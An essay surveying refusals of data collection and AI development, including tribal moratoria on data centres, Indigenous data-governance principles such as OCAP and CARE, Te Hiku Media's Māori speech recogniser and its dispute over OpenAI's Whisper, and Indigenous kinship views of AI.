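The third point of the Feminist Data Manifest-No refuses "the use of data about people in perpetuity" and commits to preparing data "to be laid to rest" when the data no longer serve the people they describe. A project team could apply this by setting an expiry date for its data and naming someone to delete them. Activists who record feminicides could still keep their records indefinitely, since they keep them for the sake of the women who were killed. The point is harder to apply to a language model, because deleting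 a web page from the training data does not remove what the model has already learned from it.

In the eighth point of the Feminist Data Manifest-No, Cifor and colleagues refuse work "about minoritized people" and commit to working with and for them. The Data Workers' Inquiry, in which moderators interviewed their own colleagues, is a fair example of what that could mean. In the ninth point, Cifor and colleagues refuse "coercive permissions" and commit to making "no" a real option in every online interaction with data-driven products.

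Pairing each objection with something to do instead answers the complaint that refusal is merely negative. But many of the commitments describe attitudes, such as understanding data as attached to bodies, so a reader could not easily check whether a researcher had kept them. The drafters also did not say who would pay for the alternatives.

### Four questions for planning a refusal

*Data Refusal From Below* (Zong and Matias, 2023) analyses refusals by four facets: autonomy, time, power and cost. People planning a refusal can treat these as questions to answer in order.

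- Autonomy: who is deciding, and for whom? A photograph may show several people, and a consent form signed by one of them ignores the rest.
- Time: does the refusal respond to harm that has happened, or prevent harm that has not?
- Power: does it merely choose among the options on offer, or create a new one?
- Cost: who gives up time, money, friends or safety, and can a group share the burden?

The planners then work out which answers they cannot change and look for ways to change the others. For example, people whose faces are in the same data set seldom know one another, so they may have to start by acting individually. People who cannot afford a lawsuit need a cheaper tactic.

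A case in Zong's thesis shows how much the answers can differ. In January 2019, IBM published about a million photographs of people from the photo-sharing site Flickr to help developers train facial recognition systems. Years earlier, some Flickr users had allowed others to reuse their pictures, often without asking the people in them. Yahoo, which had bought Flickr, had gathered 100 million photographs into a public research collection, and IBM drew on it.

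After a public outcry, IBM agreed to remove pictures on request. But it would not tell people whether they were in the data set, and anyone who wanted a picture removed had to send IBM an exact copy of it. People in Illinois brought a class action seeking $5,000 for each person affected. Campaigners elsewhere were trying to stop governments from using facial recognition, and in 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to bar its agencies from buying or using it.

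| Question | Asking IBM to delete a picture | Suing IBM in Illinois | Banning government use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | One person | A group of residents | A city, through its elected officials |
| Before or after the harm? | After | After, though damages might deter other companies | Before further harm |
| What could change? | One picture leaves IBM's copy | IBM pays compensation | City agencies cannot use the technology |
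| Who bears the cost? | The person who has to find the picture | Plaintiffs and their lawyers | Campaigners and lawmakers, over a long period |

Zong prefers the ban to the deletion request on every question except cost. That seems right, but San Francisco's ban did nothing to stop IBM from collecting faces, while the lawsuit at least attached a financial cost to the collection. A ban and a lawsuit work better together. Zong also admits that every case he examined involved a trade-off, and he leaves open whether a refusal can be collective, preventive, powerful and low-cost at once.

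The framework cannot show whether a refusal is justified, since a police department that withholds its records is also refusing. Zong and Matias address this by writing only about people subject to data collection, which is what "from below" means. They offer less guidance for cases where those people disagree among themselves.

### Artists who refuse generative AI

Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024, recruiting them through Reddit and Twitter. The artists included fan fiction writers, illustrators, a game developer and people who crochet or make pottery. Ten identified as trans, non-binary or otherwise gender non-conforming. Only one made a living mainly from their art.

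Eight of the 15 participants never used generative AI, six rarely did and one sometimes did. Nine disliked or strongly disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it. The invitation had asked for both positive and negative attitudes, but mostly sceptics responded, so Taylor and colleagues decided to study the scepticism. We can learn from their sample why some queer artists refuse generative AI, but not how many do.

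Several of the artists described not using AI as solidarity with people whose work companies had taken without asking. One no longer posted art online and shared it only in person. Another had seen fan fiction writers put requests not to scrape at the top of their stories, though she doubted the requests would stop anyone. Some artists looked for signs of AI in other people's pictures, such as the wrong number of fingers, and some community members publicly accused people they suspected of using it.

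Accusations of using AI often hurt artists who did not use it. One artist had seen others accused over pictures they had drawn themselves, and another had friends who recorded time-lapse videos of their drawing as proof. The problem has surely worsened since 2024, because counting the fingers in a picture is no longer a useful test for AI. Artists in this group also lose something when they withhold their work, because sharing art helped them make friends and helped at least one of them discover that she was queer.

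People did not always refuse AI entirely. One science fiction writer would never let AI write a story but had used it to edit pitch letters. Others enjoyed the strange pictures that early models produced. Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers could build models for such art from smaller collections, with the artists' consent. Such models would address the complaint about theft, but not the fear that managers will use AI to replace artists.

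### Universities and technology workers

Academics have begun to organise refusals too. In 2024 the American writing scholars Jennifer Sano-Franchini, Megan McIntyre and Maggie Fernandes published a guide, *Refusing GenAI in Writing Studies*. In June 2025 the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, and colleagues published an open letter against the "uncritical adoption" of AI in universities. They asked universities to resist AI in their own software and to ban it from student assignments.

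Zong and Matias's question about autonomy is useful for judging a lecturer's refusal of AI. A lecturer who declines to use AI to mark essays is refusing for herself, but when she bans it from an assignment, she decides for students whose grades depend on her. A disabled student may then lose a tool that helps with reading or writing. The ban may still be good teaching, but she has to justify it by what students learn, since she isn't the weaker party.

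Technology workers have a different advantage, because companies need them to build their products. In 2018 Google gave up Project Maven, a contract to produce surveillance software for the US military, after prolonged staff organising. Zong notes that Google retaliated against worker organising in many later cases. Timnit Gebru's departure in 2020 suggests how vulnerable a single researcher can be without that kind of collective support.

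### Native nations and data centres

The clearest recent refusals concern land. AI companies need hyperscale data centres, and developers have approached Native nations in the United States for sites.

The Muscogee (Creek) Nation in Oklahoma considered rezoning a 5,500-acre ranch it had recently acquired. TIME's *Jordan Harmon and Mackenzie Roberts* (2026) describes how two activists organised town halls, where citizens raised concerns about the environment and the strain on resources. The National Council rejected the plan in November 2025. The Nation already uses land on the ranch to produce its own food, according to Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026).

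A start-up asked the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a letter of intent. The council instead voted 24–0 for a moratorium on generative AI and hyperscale data centre development, according to *Seminole Nation bans data center development on tribal lands* (Buffalo's Fire, 2026). Turtle Talk dates the vote to 7 March 2026 and quotes a clause that also bars "any inquiries, discussions" with developers during the moratorium. The clause protects the Nation from secret talks, but it also keeps the council from learning what terms it could have obtained. Honor the Earth, an Indigenous environmental organisation, had given the council fact sheets, according to *First Tribal Council to Block Data Center Development on Tribal Lands* (Native News Online).

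On 7 May the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina voted 11 to 0 for an indefinite moratorium on data centers (McKie, *Dinilawigi approves indefinite moratorium on data centers*, 2026). In October the Northern Cheyenne Tribe in Montana went further, unanimously approving an immediate ban. The council cited pressure on water and possible increases in utility bills (Buffalo's Fire, *Data center developments banned by Northern Cheyenne Tribal Council*, 2026). The ban covers current and future projects, including any that developers call a "cloud campus" or a cryptocurrency mine. An earlier proposal had stalled in 2025 after the council was ousted, so even a popular refusal may depend on a stable government.

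The Cherokee Nation, based in Oklahoma, appointed a task force before it restricted hyperscale data centres. Tom's Hardware reported that 64% of the 1,593 citizens surveyed opposed building them in the reservation. After the task force's report appeared on 5 August, the Nation banned them on land that it owns or that the federal government holds in trust for it. Much of the reservation belongs to other people. On that land, the Nation can only withhold its support from developers who fail to consult it, as its chief said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo.

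Projects outside a nation's land are harder to stop. Many don't need a federal permit that would require officials to consult tribes, according to Tribal Business News. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation has sued over a facility next to its territory in New York. Rickert (2026) reported in *Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe Opposes Hyperscale Data Center Development Near Akwesasne* that the tribe formally opposed hyperscale development on or near its land. In Oklahoma, the city of Sand Springs approved a Google data centre on the Osage reservation in February 2026, and construction is due to start in 2027.

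Other nations have welcomed data centres. The Colusa Indian Community in California plans an AI campus with more than 100 megawatts of generating capacity. The Forest County Potawatomi have run a commercial data centre in Milwaukee since 2013. The Hoopa Valley Tribe opened a small one in July 2026 to run its own broadband network, which is close to the alternative that theorists of refusal have in mind. Like the Seminole and the Northern Cheyenne, these nations claim that the decision is theirs.

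Communities without tribal sovereignty have used planning law to refuse AI data centres. In Pinal County, Arizona, a developer cut its plan by 80%, capped its use of fresh water and promised to pay for the energy infrastructure. The county's supervisors still rejected the rezoning by 4 votes to 1 on 26 August 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. Several Arizona city councils had already rejected AI data centres unanimously (Perkins Coie, *The Rack Report*, 2026).

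### Who pays, and who gets left out

Cifor and colleagues concede that "not everyone can safely refuse". Zong reports that citizens at American airports may decline a face scan but then undergo extra screening, while non-citizens have no choice. When the sociologist Janet Vertesi tried to hide her pregnancy from companies in 2014, she paid in cash, built her own phone and lost touch with some relatives. Few expectant mothers have the resources to do the same, so a right to refuse may mainly benefit people who already have money and secure immigration status.

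Benjamin replies that the burden should move to institutions. A ban on face scans would protect a traveller without papers as well as a professor. Groups can also take on this burden for their members. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition sued Los Angeles police for records of a predictive policing programme, so people on the programme's lists did not each have to fight for information. These approaches help where campaigners can win a law or a lawsuit, but they do little for an asylum seeker at the border today.

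Another difficulty is that one person's refusal barely affects a large pool of data. Theilen, Baur and colleagues note in *Feminist data protection* that companies use information about some individuals to sort whole groups, including people who never supplied any. Researchers have also gone on using copies of machine learning data sets after their makers withdrew them for ethical reasons. Data cooperatives are one response. Members of the Spanish cooperative Salus pool their health records and set the terms on which researchers may use them. This works for medical records because researchers cannot easily get them elsewhere. Artists have less bargaining power because a developer can train on other pictures.

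Refusal can also leave people out of things they want. If many Black people removed their faces from training data, facial recognition might make more mistakes about them, but if they stayed in, they would help improve a tool that police use against them. Zong concludes that they should contest the technology itself. The argument is persuasive for police surveillance but much weaker for medical AI, where an accurate system could save the lives of the people missing from the data. The Canadian government's health surveys had left out First Nations, which hurt them when officials allocated resources. First Nations responded by designing their own survey, which let them reject the government's method without giving up the benefits of being counted.

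### When others build the system anyway

A company refused in one place can try another, so a local refusal may push a project towards people less able to resist. A data centre developer can look for a county with fewer objections, and when Google wanted more varied faces, its contractors photographed homeless people. Finding an alternative is harder when refusals spread, as they have begun to in 2026, because fewer places are left and costs rise. Nobody has yet shown that these refusals have slowed the training of AI models.

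People can still refuse to use a system they could not stop. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) suggests that, with large general-purpose models, individuals could withhold their data from a particular application, and communities could contest how developers use data across a whole field, such as health care. The paper also argues that communities should be able to refuse such models altogether. A hospital or a school can do that, and San Francisco's agencies did it for facial recognition.

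These refusals do not protect a community from a system that can harm people who never use it. The Seminole Nation can keep data centres off its land, but if someone elsewhere used AI to make a pathogen, its citizens would be as exposed as anyone. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven had the same limit, since the US military continued the work with other contractors. To prevent a system that could harm non-users from being built, refusers would need to control something that developers cannot replace, such as advanced chips, or persuade governments to refuse together. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence would be a refusal of that kind. By Zong and Matias's four questions, it would be collective, preventive, powerful and very costly to organise.

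## Governing data under Indigenous authority

A community that refuses one developer may want to work with another, and it then needs rules about who can use its data and who profits. Indigenous peoples have been writing such rules since the 1990s, because privacy and copyright law gave them little protection.

### What privacy and copyright law miss

Privacy law protects individuals who can be identified from the data. Once a health agency has removed members' names from a tribe's records, it can usually publish figures that shame the whole tribe. Individual consent can also leave the group unprotected. In the 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe for work on diabetes. Donors signed a broad consent form, but nobody asked the tribe before researchers used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The university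 paid $700,000 to settle the dispute in 2010. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of this case as evidence that research on Indigenous peoples can harm them.

Copyright protects an identifiable author's original work for a limited time, usually the author's life plus 50 or 70 years. A song that a people has sung for centuries has no known author, and any term would have expired long ago, so the law treats it as public domain. Rights in a recording of the song often belong to whoever made it. *AI Music Scraping Sparks Fears for Indigenous Cultural Rights* (Husband, 2026) reports alarm among Indigenous artists and intellectual property experts about the scraping of Māori, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander music. A living songwriter whose album is in a training set may have a claim against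 the developer, but her people usually have none for the older melodies in it.

The public domain is valuable because it lets writers and scholars reuse old material without having to find someone to ask for permission. It also avoids claims with no author and no end date, which would be hard to settle when several peoples share a story. Supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty can reply that much of this knowledge became public only because an outsider published it. That reply is persuasive for restricted ceremonies and genealogies, but much less so for everyday words that anyone can hear on the radio. Recorded speech, which AI developers need, doesn't fit clearly into either category.

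### OCAP and CARE

In 1998, First Nations in Canada formally asserted the OCAP principles against the federal government's claims of authority (Yew, Creasey and colleagues 2026, *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*). The CARE principles, written for Indigenous peoples everywhere, followed in 2019.

| Principle | Meaning | Example: a collection of recorded speech |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership (OCAP) | A community owns information about itself collectively, as a person owns personal information | The recordings belong to the community, whoever held the microphone |
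| Control (OCAP) | The community can direct every stage of research that affects it | It approves the questions, the recording and any later use |
| Access (OCAP) | The community can get its data wherever they are, and decides who else can | A university hands over copies on request |
| Possession (OCAP) | The community physically holds the data | The files are on its own servers |
| Collective benefit (CARE) | The people whom the data describe benefit from their use | Income and tools go back to the speakers |
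| Authority to control (CARE) | Outsiders recognise the people's right to govern the data | A developer approaches the community's governing body first |
| Responsibility (CARE) | Users show how their work supports the people's self-determination | The developer reports what it did and trains local staff |
| Ethics (CARE) | The people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage | The community can stop a harmful use, such as cloning an elder's voice |

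Possession is the most practical of the eight principles. A community may formally own its health records and still be unable to use them if a government department holds the only copy. CARE has no equivalent principle because its drafters wrote mainly for outsiders who already hold the data.

The CARE principles are also meant to complement an existing standard. In 2016 Mark Wilkinson and colleagues proposed that research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, or FAIR. They worried that data lose their value when a project ends and nobody can find or interpret the files. Their technical remedy was to give every data set a unique identifier, a good description and a standard format. FAIR data need not be open to everyone, as long as the conditions for access are clear. But the FAIR standards don't settle who sets those conditions. A university could keep a FAIR database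 of a tribe's DNA under terms that it wrote alone. The CARE principles give the tribe a say in the terms, and the FAIR descriptions help the tribe find the database.

Neither OCAP nor CARE sets a threshold for compliance. A company can say it follows CARE, but a reader would need to see its agreements with particular communities to know whether it does.

### Finding the data and deciding who speaks for them

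Brown and colleagues turn the principles into a working method for universities. Its three connected parts are finding the data, governing them and maintaining a relationship with the community.

Locating data is an early step because nobody can govern a collection they don't know exists. New Zealand's universities cannot track Māori research data in their own systems and "have no idea what data they have", as Brown and colleagues put it. These researchers want each data set to carry a record of its origins, the people and places it concerns, and the conditions for using it.

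A search may also show that the data are missing or were collected to answer the wrong questions. Gupta, Stephenson and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here*, cite an Urban Indian Health Institute count of 5,712 missing or murdered Indigenous people in the United States, only 116 of whom appeared in federal databases. The Tucson Indian Center in Arizona has served Native people since 1963. Baysa, Lopez and Fred explain in *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms* that for years the centre designed nearly all its forms and surveys to answer someone else's questions.

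Brown and colleagues place authority over data with Māori at whatever scale suits the data, whether a tribe (*iwi*), a subtribe (*hapū*) or another Māori collective. They say universities should build the structures for this but can never claim the sovereignty. That is sensible, though it gives no rule for data that concern several tribes, or for a subtribe that disagrees with its tribe. Deciding who has authority is even harder in cities, where about 70% of Indigenous people live, according to Gupta and colleagues. A centre like the one in Tucson may serve citizens of many nations, each with its own government.

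### Free, prior and informed consent

The community should decide without pressure, before anyone collects or uses the data, and with knowledge of the purposes and risks. The last condition is the hardest to meet for AI because, while a diabetes researcher can describe a study, the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything its customers will do with it.

*IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in the Canadian Arctic that took consent seriously. The research group, based at Carleton University, had worked with an Inuit organisation, the Kitikmeot Heritage Society, for more than a decade. It obtained a licence from the Nunavut Research Institute and approval from the university's ethics board. At a four-day workshop in January 2024, Inuit participants explained how muskoxen matter to their culture and livelihoods. The group then took almost two years,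 working mostly by phone and video call, to turn these conversations into a list of nine kinds of Indigenous knowledge, and Inuit partners defined terms in their own way.

The researchers used the list to search 417 public documents, about 31,000 pages, for passages about Indigenous knowledge. This part of the project follows OCAP less closely, because the researchers ran the documents through other companies' closed models, which left the processing in those companies' possession alone. Two professors and a doctoral student who work closely with Indigenous communities judged a sample of the matching sentences, but the communities themselves have yet to validate the results. The risk was low because the documents were already public, though companies use the same argument when people complain about scraping.

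### Terms, hosting and enforcement

A community that shares data can set terms in several ways, including through a licence, which binds users who accept it much like a contract. *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (RNZ, 2024) lists the conditions that RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, Te Hiku Media and other partners attached to recordings for a project to build such tools. Nobody may make money from access to the recordings or reuse them beyond what the partners agreed. RNZ supplies only unrestricted material it has already broadcast. The partners also check how well the tools handle dialects and old names.

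The organisation Local Contexts provides Traditional Knowledge labels, which have no legal force. A community chooses a label and writes its own explanation, which might ask people not to use a song commercially or to listen to it only in a certain season. A museum that doesn't yet have a community's instructions can attach a notice instead. The IEEE, an international engineers' association, has also written a voluntary recommended practice, number 2890, for recording which people and place data came from. Labels help well-meaning archivists a great deal, but software that copies text from web pages in bulk may drop them.

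OCAP's possession principle applies to hosting. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that people at Papawai Marae, a Māori community centre, are considering how to bring home data about their land and water and host them on that land. Small tools make local hosting easier. Telkom University (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice that can run offline on a local machine. Its developers, Keegan and Eng, built it from less than eight hours of good recordings. Its word error rate, the share of words that come out wrong, was 6.78%.

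Enforcement is the weakest step. A community that still holds the data can cut off a partner who breaks the agreement, and one with a signed contract can sue. But a community may have only a public complaint against a stranger who copied the files from a website. Brown and colleagues' method does not solve this problem, because it is meant for universities that want to cooperate. It is also a conceptual proposal, so the cost of carrying it out across a university is unknown.

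### How Te Hiku Media taught a computer Māori

Te Hiku Media has gone through most of these steps. It began in December 1990 as a radio station belonging to five tribes in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. It interviewed native-speaking elders on air to help revive the region's language, and it kept the tapes. Te Hiku's staff recount this history in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022). In May 2013, elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that started the station's digital work, so Te Hiku knew who could authorise it.

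By 2017 Te Hiku had digitised thousands of hours of audio, but transcribing it by hand was very slow. That year the Māori Language Commission, Vodafone and Google ran a campaign that collected more than 67,000 place names for an app to help people pronounce them. According to Waatea News (2022), Google then told its partners that its voice platform could not recognise Māori, and the app was never released. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, concluded that big technology companies are sometimes more interested in marketing.

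Te Hiku decided to build its own speech recogniser, with a grant from a Māori language fund. Staff first explained the project to elders and invited them to the station to read phrases aloud. They soon needed many more voices, including children and people who had learned Māori as a second language, so they ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori ("Speak Māori"). In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and recorded over 200,000 phrases, or more than 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The United Nations telecommunications agency, the ITU, reports that Te Hiku also had 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio from native speakers.

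*Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues at Te Hiku, reports that Te Hiku's first model learned from nearly 400 hours of labelled speech. A later model handles both Māori and New Zealand English, since many speakers switch between them, and has 120 million parameters, against 1,550 million in the largest versions of OpenAI's Whisper. The word error rate has fallen from 27% to 10% since the first version. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) repeats a figure of 92% accuracy from Time magazine, which also found that Te Hiku's system outperformed those of major international companies. These results are at least two years old and don't show which system performs best now.

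### A benchmark that nobody else can use

Duncan and colleagues measured the 10% on their own test set, Te Taumata. FLEURS, a widely used multilingual benchmark, is a weak test of Māori. It has only four Māori speakers, two of whom pronounce the language poorly. Its sentences are translated from Wikipedia and mention Māori people only four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand centuries ago. One translation describes heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional weight.

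Te Taumata contains 89,277 words of mostly natural conversation from 37 speakers. One part covers elders born before 1930, who grew up with little English at home. Te Hiku prioritises that part because it wants learners to hear and copy the older sound of the language. When the model improved on the elders' speech but got slightly worse on that of younger and bilingual speakers, the team accepted the loss. A company seeking the most customers would probably have made the opposite choice, which is the best argument for letting a community set the target.

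As the recogniser got better at transcribing the elders, its results on FLEURS got worse. Duncan and colleagues take this as further evidence that FLEURS is unsuitable. The model may instead have been specialising in the voices and dialect of Te Hiku's archive, which they acknowledge favours the far north. Outsiders can't easily tell, because Te Hiku does not publish the test set, to protect the community's sovereignty over it. Researchers who work on Māori speech can ask to collaborate. The policy is reasonable, but most people can't check the 10% figure themselves.

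### The guardianship licence and the rejected offers

People read phrases for the campaign under Te Hiku's *kaitiakitanga* licence. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and under the licence Te Hiku cares for the data without owning them. Users must respect the people the data came from and return any benefit to them. Te Hiku decides on requests for access following Māori custom. According to the licence, Te Hiku does not publish its data as open source because most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open technology, so others would gain most. Te Hiku calls the licence a work in progress.

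Te Hiku declined an offer from Lionbridge, an American translation and marketing firm, according to the blog of the Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru. In Context's article *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, Jones said that Te Hiku had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. "Ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori," he said.

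Te Hiku could afford to refuse the offer because it had other funding. The New Zealand government awarded it NZ$13 million for Papa Reo, a language platform whose partners, Scoop reported, include Cambridge University's speech group and Mozilla. Te Hiku was the only community-led organisation to win that type of funding. A poorly funded station would find the same offer much harder to refuse.

### Whisper

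Refusing the companies did not keep the Māori language out of their models. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. According to Context, 1,381 of those hours were in Māori, more than three times the amount of labelled audio used to train Te Hiku's first model.

Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected to Whisper on Te Hiku's behalf in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. In a passage that Simon Willison (2023) quoted, they asked where OpenAI had got its Indigenous data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to build something from the data and release the result. OpenAI did not respond when Context asked for comment. Jones thought the technology could help revive Indigenous languages, but he was concerned that a non-Māori organisation had released a Māori speech model with little regard for bias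 or intellectual property.

Māori-language recordings made up only about 0.2% of Whisper's training audio. If every Māori speaker had withheld their recordings, OpenAI could still have built Whisper, but it would not have been usable in Māori.

OpenAI could not easily have undone its decision to use the Māori recordings. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a public request on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user named mmitchell proposed that developers consult Māori and then retrain Whisper without the Māori data. The reply was that the user had posted under the English-only version. Removing the data dependably would require training again from the start, which is expensive for a large model, because researchers have found no reliable way to make a trained model forget particular data. OpenAI had also published Whisper for anyone to download, so the old version would remain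 on other people's computers.

The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which publishes online dictionaries of Indigenous languages, forbids unauthorised data mining. Azin and colleagues recount a case in which it demanded the deletion of data that someone had improperly extracted and placed in AI repositories. Such a demand is worth making early, before more developers download the files.

### Law and policy in 2026

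The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, comes closest to a worldwide rule on Indigenous authority over data. Under Article 31, Indigenous peoples have the right to control and protect their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, and to hold intellectual property over them. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States were the only countries to vote against the declaration, and all four have since endorsed it. But it is not a treaty, and nobody can sue an AI company under it. *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, a September 2026 opinion piece in *UN Chronicle* by Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park, calls for Indigenous peoples to have real authority over how developers use their data and languages. The article does not commit the UN to anything.

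Canada's OCAP principles are the oldest. A 2021 law commits the federal government to bring its laws into line with the Declaration, but OCAP is not itself a statute, so First Nations rely on making it a condition of cooperation. In PolCommTech's *Indigenous Governance, Digital Sovereignty and AI Policy* (2026), Jonathan Dewar, who heads the First Nations Information Governance Centre, said that First Nations are now building their own institutions to govern data and pointed to gaps in the federal programme for sovereign computing infrastructure.

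In New Zealand, Māori claims rest on the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840. Brown and colleagues cite a Waitangi Tribunal report in support of treating Māori data as a *taonga*, or treasured possession. The national statistics agency has guidelines for using Māori data in its large research database, but these don't apply to foreign companies. In July the Privacy Commissioner argued that protecting privacy has to go together with recognising Māori perspectives on data (Tukaki, 2026, *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data*). Before the 2026 election the Labour Party promised an Office of AI, an online safety regulator and protections for artists (Tukaki, 2026, *AI ON OUR TERMS*). The protections for artists would help Māori musicians, but they would cover traditional songs only if the drafters allowed collective claims.

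The Maiam nayri Wingara collective produced Australia's Indigenous data principles in 2018. In 2024 the federal government issued a framework for how its own agencies should govern Indigenous data. The framework gives Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people more say over official statistics, but doesn't address the music scraping that Husband describes.

In the United States, federally recognised tribes can restrict data collection on their reservations. Michael Running Wolf, who founded the nonprofit Indigenous in AI, told Context that this authority ends at the reservation border, and that people who collect data have no legal duty to pay a community or share the results. A tribe's authority does not cover, for example, a video that a Cheyenne speaker records in Denver. Traci Morris, of the Tribal Nations Policy Institute, has argued for tribal digital sovereignty, a wider idea that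 covers a nation's models, code, contracts and data centres as well as its data. Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* reports that she and other experts made this case to investors in November 2026. Investors can ask a company about consent before any law requires it, but this approach depends on investors who care about the answer.

### Disagreement among Māori

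Jones wants Māori to decide whether Siri speaks Māori, which raises the question of which Māori should decide. Taiuru told Context that Indigenous peoples without sovereignty over their data "will simply be re-colonised", but in a blog post called Māori "perhaps the biggest culprit" in commercialising the language. Taiuru's examples include Māori who created terms for Android phones and Samsung printers but did not share them, and an online dictionary that charges its users. Taiuru complained that nobody speaks out until the practice threatens a Māori-owned business.

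This is a fair challenge to Te Hiku, which gains standing and funding from its role as guardian. Te Hiku responds that it belongs to five tribes and puts any benefit back into the language. That defence works well inside those tribes, but a speaker of a southern dialect has no vote at Te Hiku and could reasonably want a say in a tool that the whole country may end up using.

Protecting knowledge can also hinder language revival. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, by Te Hiku's staff, acknowledges that people sometimes guard knowledge so closely that their own relatives cannot learn it. It adds that 84% of the members of Te Hiku's tribes live outside the Far North, so most depend on online access. The government wants a million basic speakers of Māori by 2040, and a learner in Auckland might prefer a decent Māori voice on her phone now to a better one under Māori control later. Te Hiku makes the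 tools itself and puts its broadcasts online, which avoids this choice as long as its tools keep up with the companies'.

### Sovereignty as a product

Governments and technology companies have taken up the word "sovereignty" for their own purposes. Yew and colleagues describe companies selling "sovereign" data centres, cloud services and language models to governments, businesses and communities, and compare these sellers to the foreign oil companies that held concessions in the Middle East. They worry that the seller gets to define what sovereignty means. A government may own a data centre and still depend on the supplier for repairs, software and new hardware.

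Te Hiku has some of this dependence, since it trained its bilingual speech recogniser with NVIDIA's software. NVIDIA, which also promotes sovereign AI to governments, publicises Te Hiku's work. The arrangement seems harmless, because Te Hiku keeps its data and its model and can change suppliers. A community that is offered a "sovereign" language model could ask whether it would still have the recordings, the trained model and a machine to run them on if the supplier left.

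Governments use the term "data sovereignty" in a way that can exclude Indigenous peoples. A national programme usually counts data as sovereign if they stay within the country's borders and under its laws. A First Nation's health records on a federally funded computer in Ontario would meet that standard even if the First Nation had no say in who used them.

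## Designing AI by Indigenous protocols

Because Te Hiku Media controlled its recordings, it could choose what its speech recogniser was for, but the recogniser is otherwise fairly ordinary software. Some Indigenous scholars and artists want to change how people design AI. They start by asking what people and machines might owe each other.

### Making kin with machines

In 2017 Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, published "Resisting Reduction", an essay against the idea of a technological singularity, the point at which self-improving machines overtake human intelligence and transform the world. Ito objected that believers in the singularity think computers can simulate everything that matters. Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) wrote *Making Kin with the Machines* for an essay contest on the theme. They agreed with Ito that everything is connected, but thought his essay still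 put human flourishing first. They asked whether and how Indigenous peoples, many of whom count animals, plants, rocks and wind among their relations, could include AI as well.

Jason Edward Lewis, a professor of computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal, wrote the essay with three colleagues, one Hawaiian, one Cree and one Lakota, who each contributed an account. They stressed that none of them spoke for a whole people.

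The Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista begins with the story of Hāloa, a stillborn child from whose body grew taro, the staple food of Hawaiians. A second child, named after him, tended the plant, which fed the generations that followed. Hawaiians still avoid arguing at meals when poi (pounded taro) is on the table. Arista suggests thinking of AI as *ʻĀIna*, a pun on *ʻāina*, the word for land. A good relationship is one that has *pono*, a balance that people judge by the health of both the land and its people. An AI system that only adds to its developers' wealth and power would fail this test even if it worked perfectly.

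Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, points out that the Cree language classes things as animate or inanimate, and that a thing's class can change. A record player is animate and a record is not, while some toys are animate only while a child is playing with them. When Pechawis asked the language keeper Keith Goulet whether Cree people would accept AI as kin, Goulet began with the words for addressing an AI younger or older than oneself. He would accept one himself, but would treat it differently from a grandchild, as he would a baby giraffe. When Pechawis raised the idea at a dinner party of mostly Native friends, most were against it, some vehemently. One wrote afterwards that companies had already developed AI as an exploitative technology, and that this was a bad start for a relative.

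In the Lakota account, the artist Suzanne Kite explains that spirits come from elsewhere and humans can't create them, and that stones can be ancestors that speak and want to help. Since people make computers from stones and metals, a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines that supply them. The Lakota have a ceremony for making human relatives, the *huŋká*, and anyone who asks for it should first consider whether they can provide the feast and gifts it requires.

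### How kinship differs from use and control

Lewis and colleagues want people and AI systems to have duties to each other. Lewis told Davidson (2020) that people should treat these systems with respect "and teach them to treat us with respect". This approach differs from seeing AI as a tool, which leads people to ask who uses it and whom it hurts, or as a threat, which leads them to look for ways to limit it or make it pursue what people intend.

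Teaching a system respect is the hard part, and it is close to what alignment researchers are trying to do. Kinship describes the result people might want, a considerate helper instead of a slave or a tyrant. The *huŋká* works because both people understand what they are taking on, but kinship gives an engineer no way to check whether a system has learned respect or only imitates it.

Pechawis is "not worried about rogue hyper-intelligences" that set out to destroy humanity, but fears extremely powerful systems that work for governments and corporations and repeat their makers' mistakes with greater consequences and less accountability. This is reasonable, but it gives no reason to dismiss the fear of rogue AI. Competition could lead companies to lose control of their systems or to use them for bad ends, and both are dangerous.

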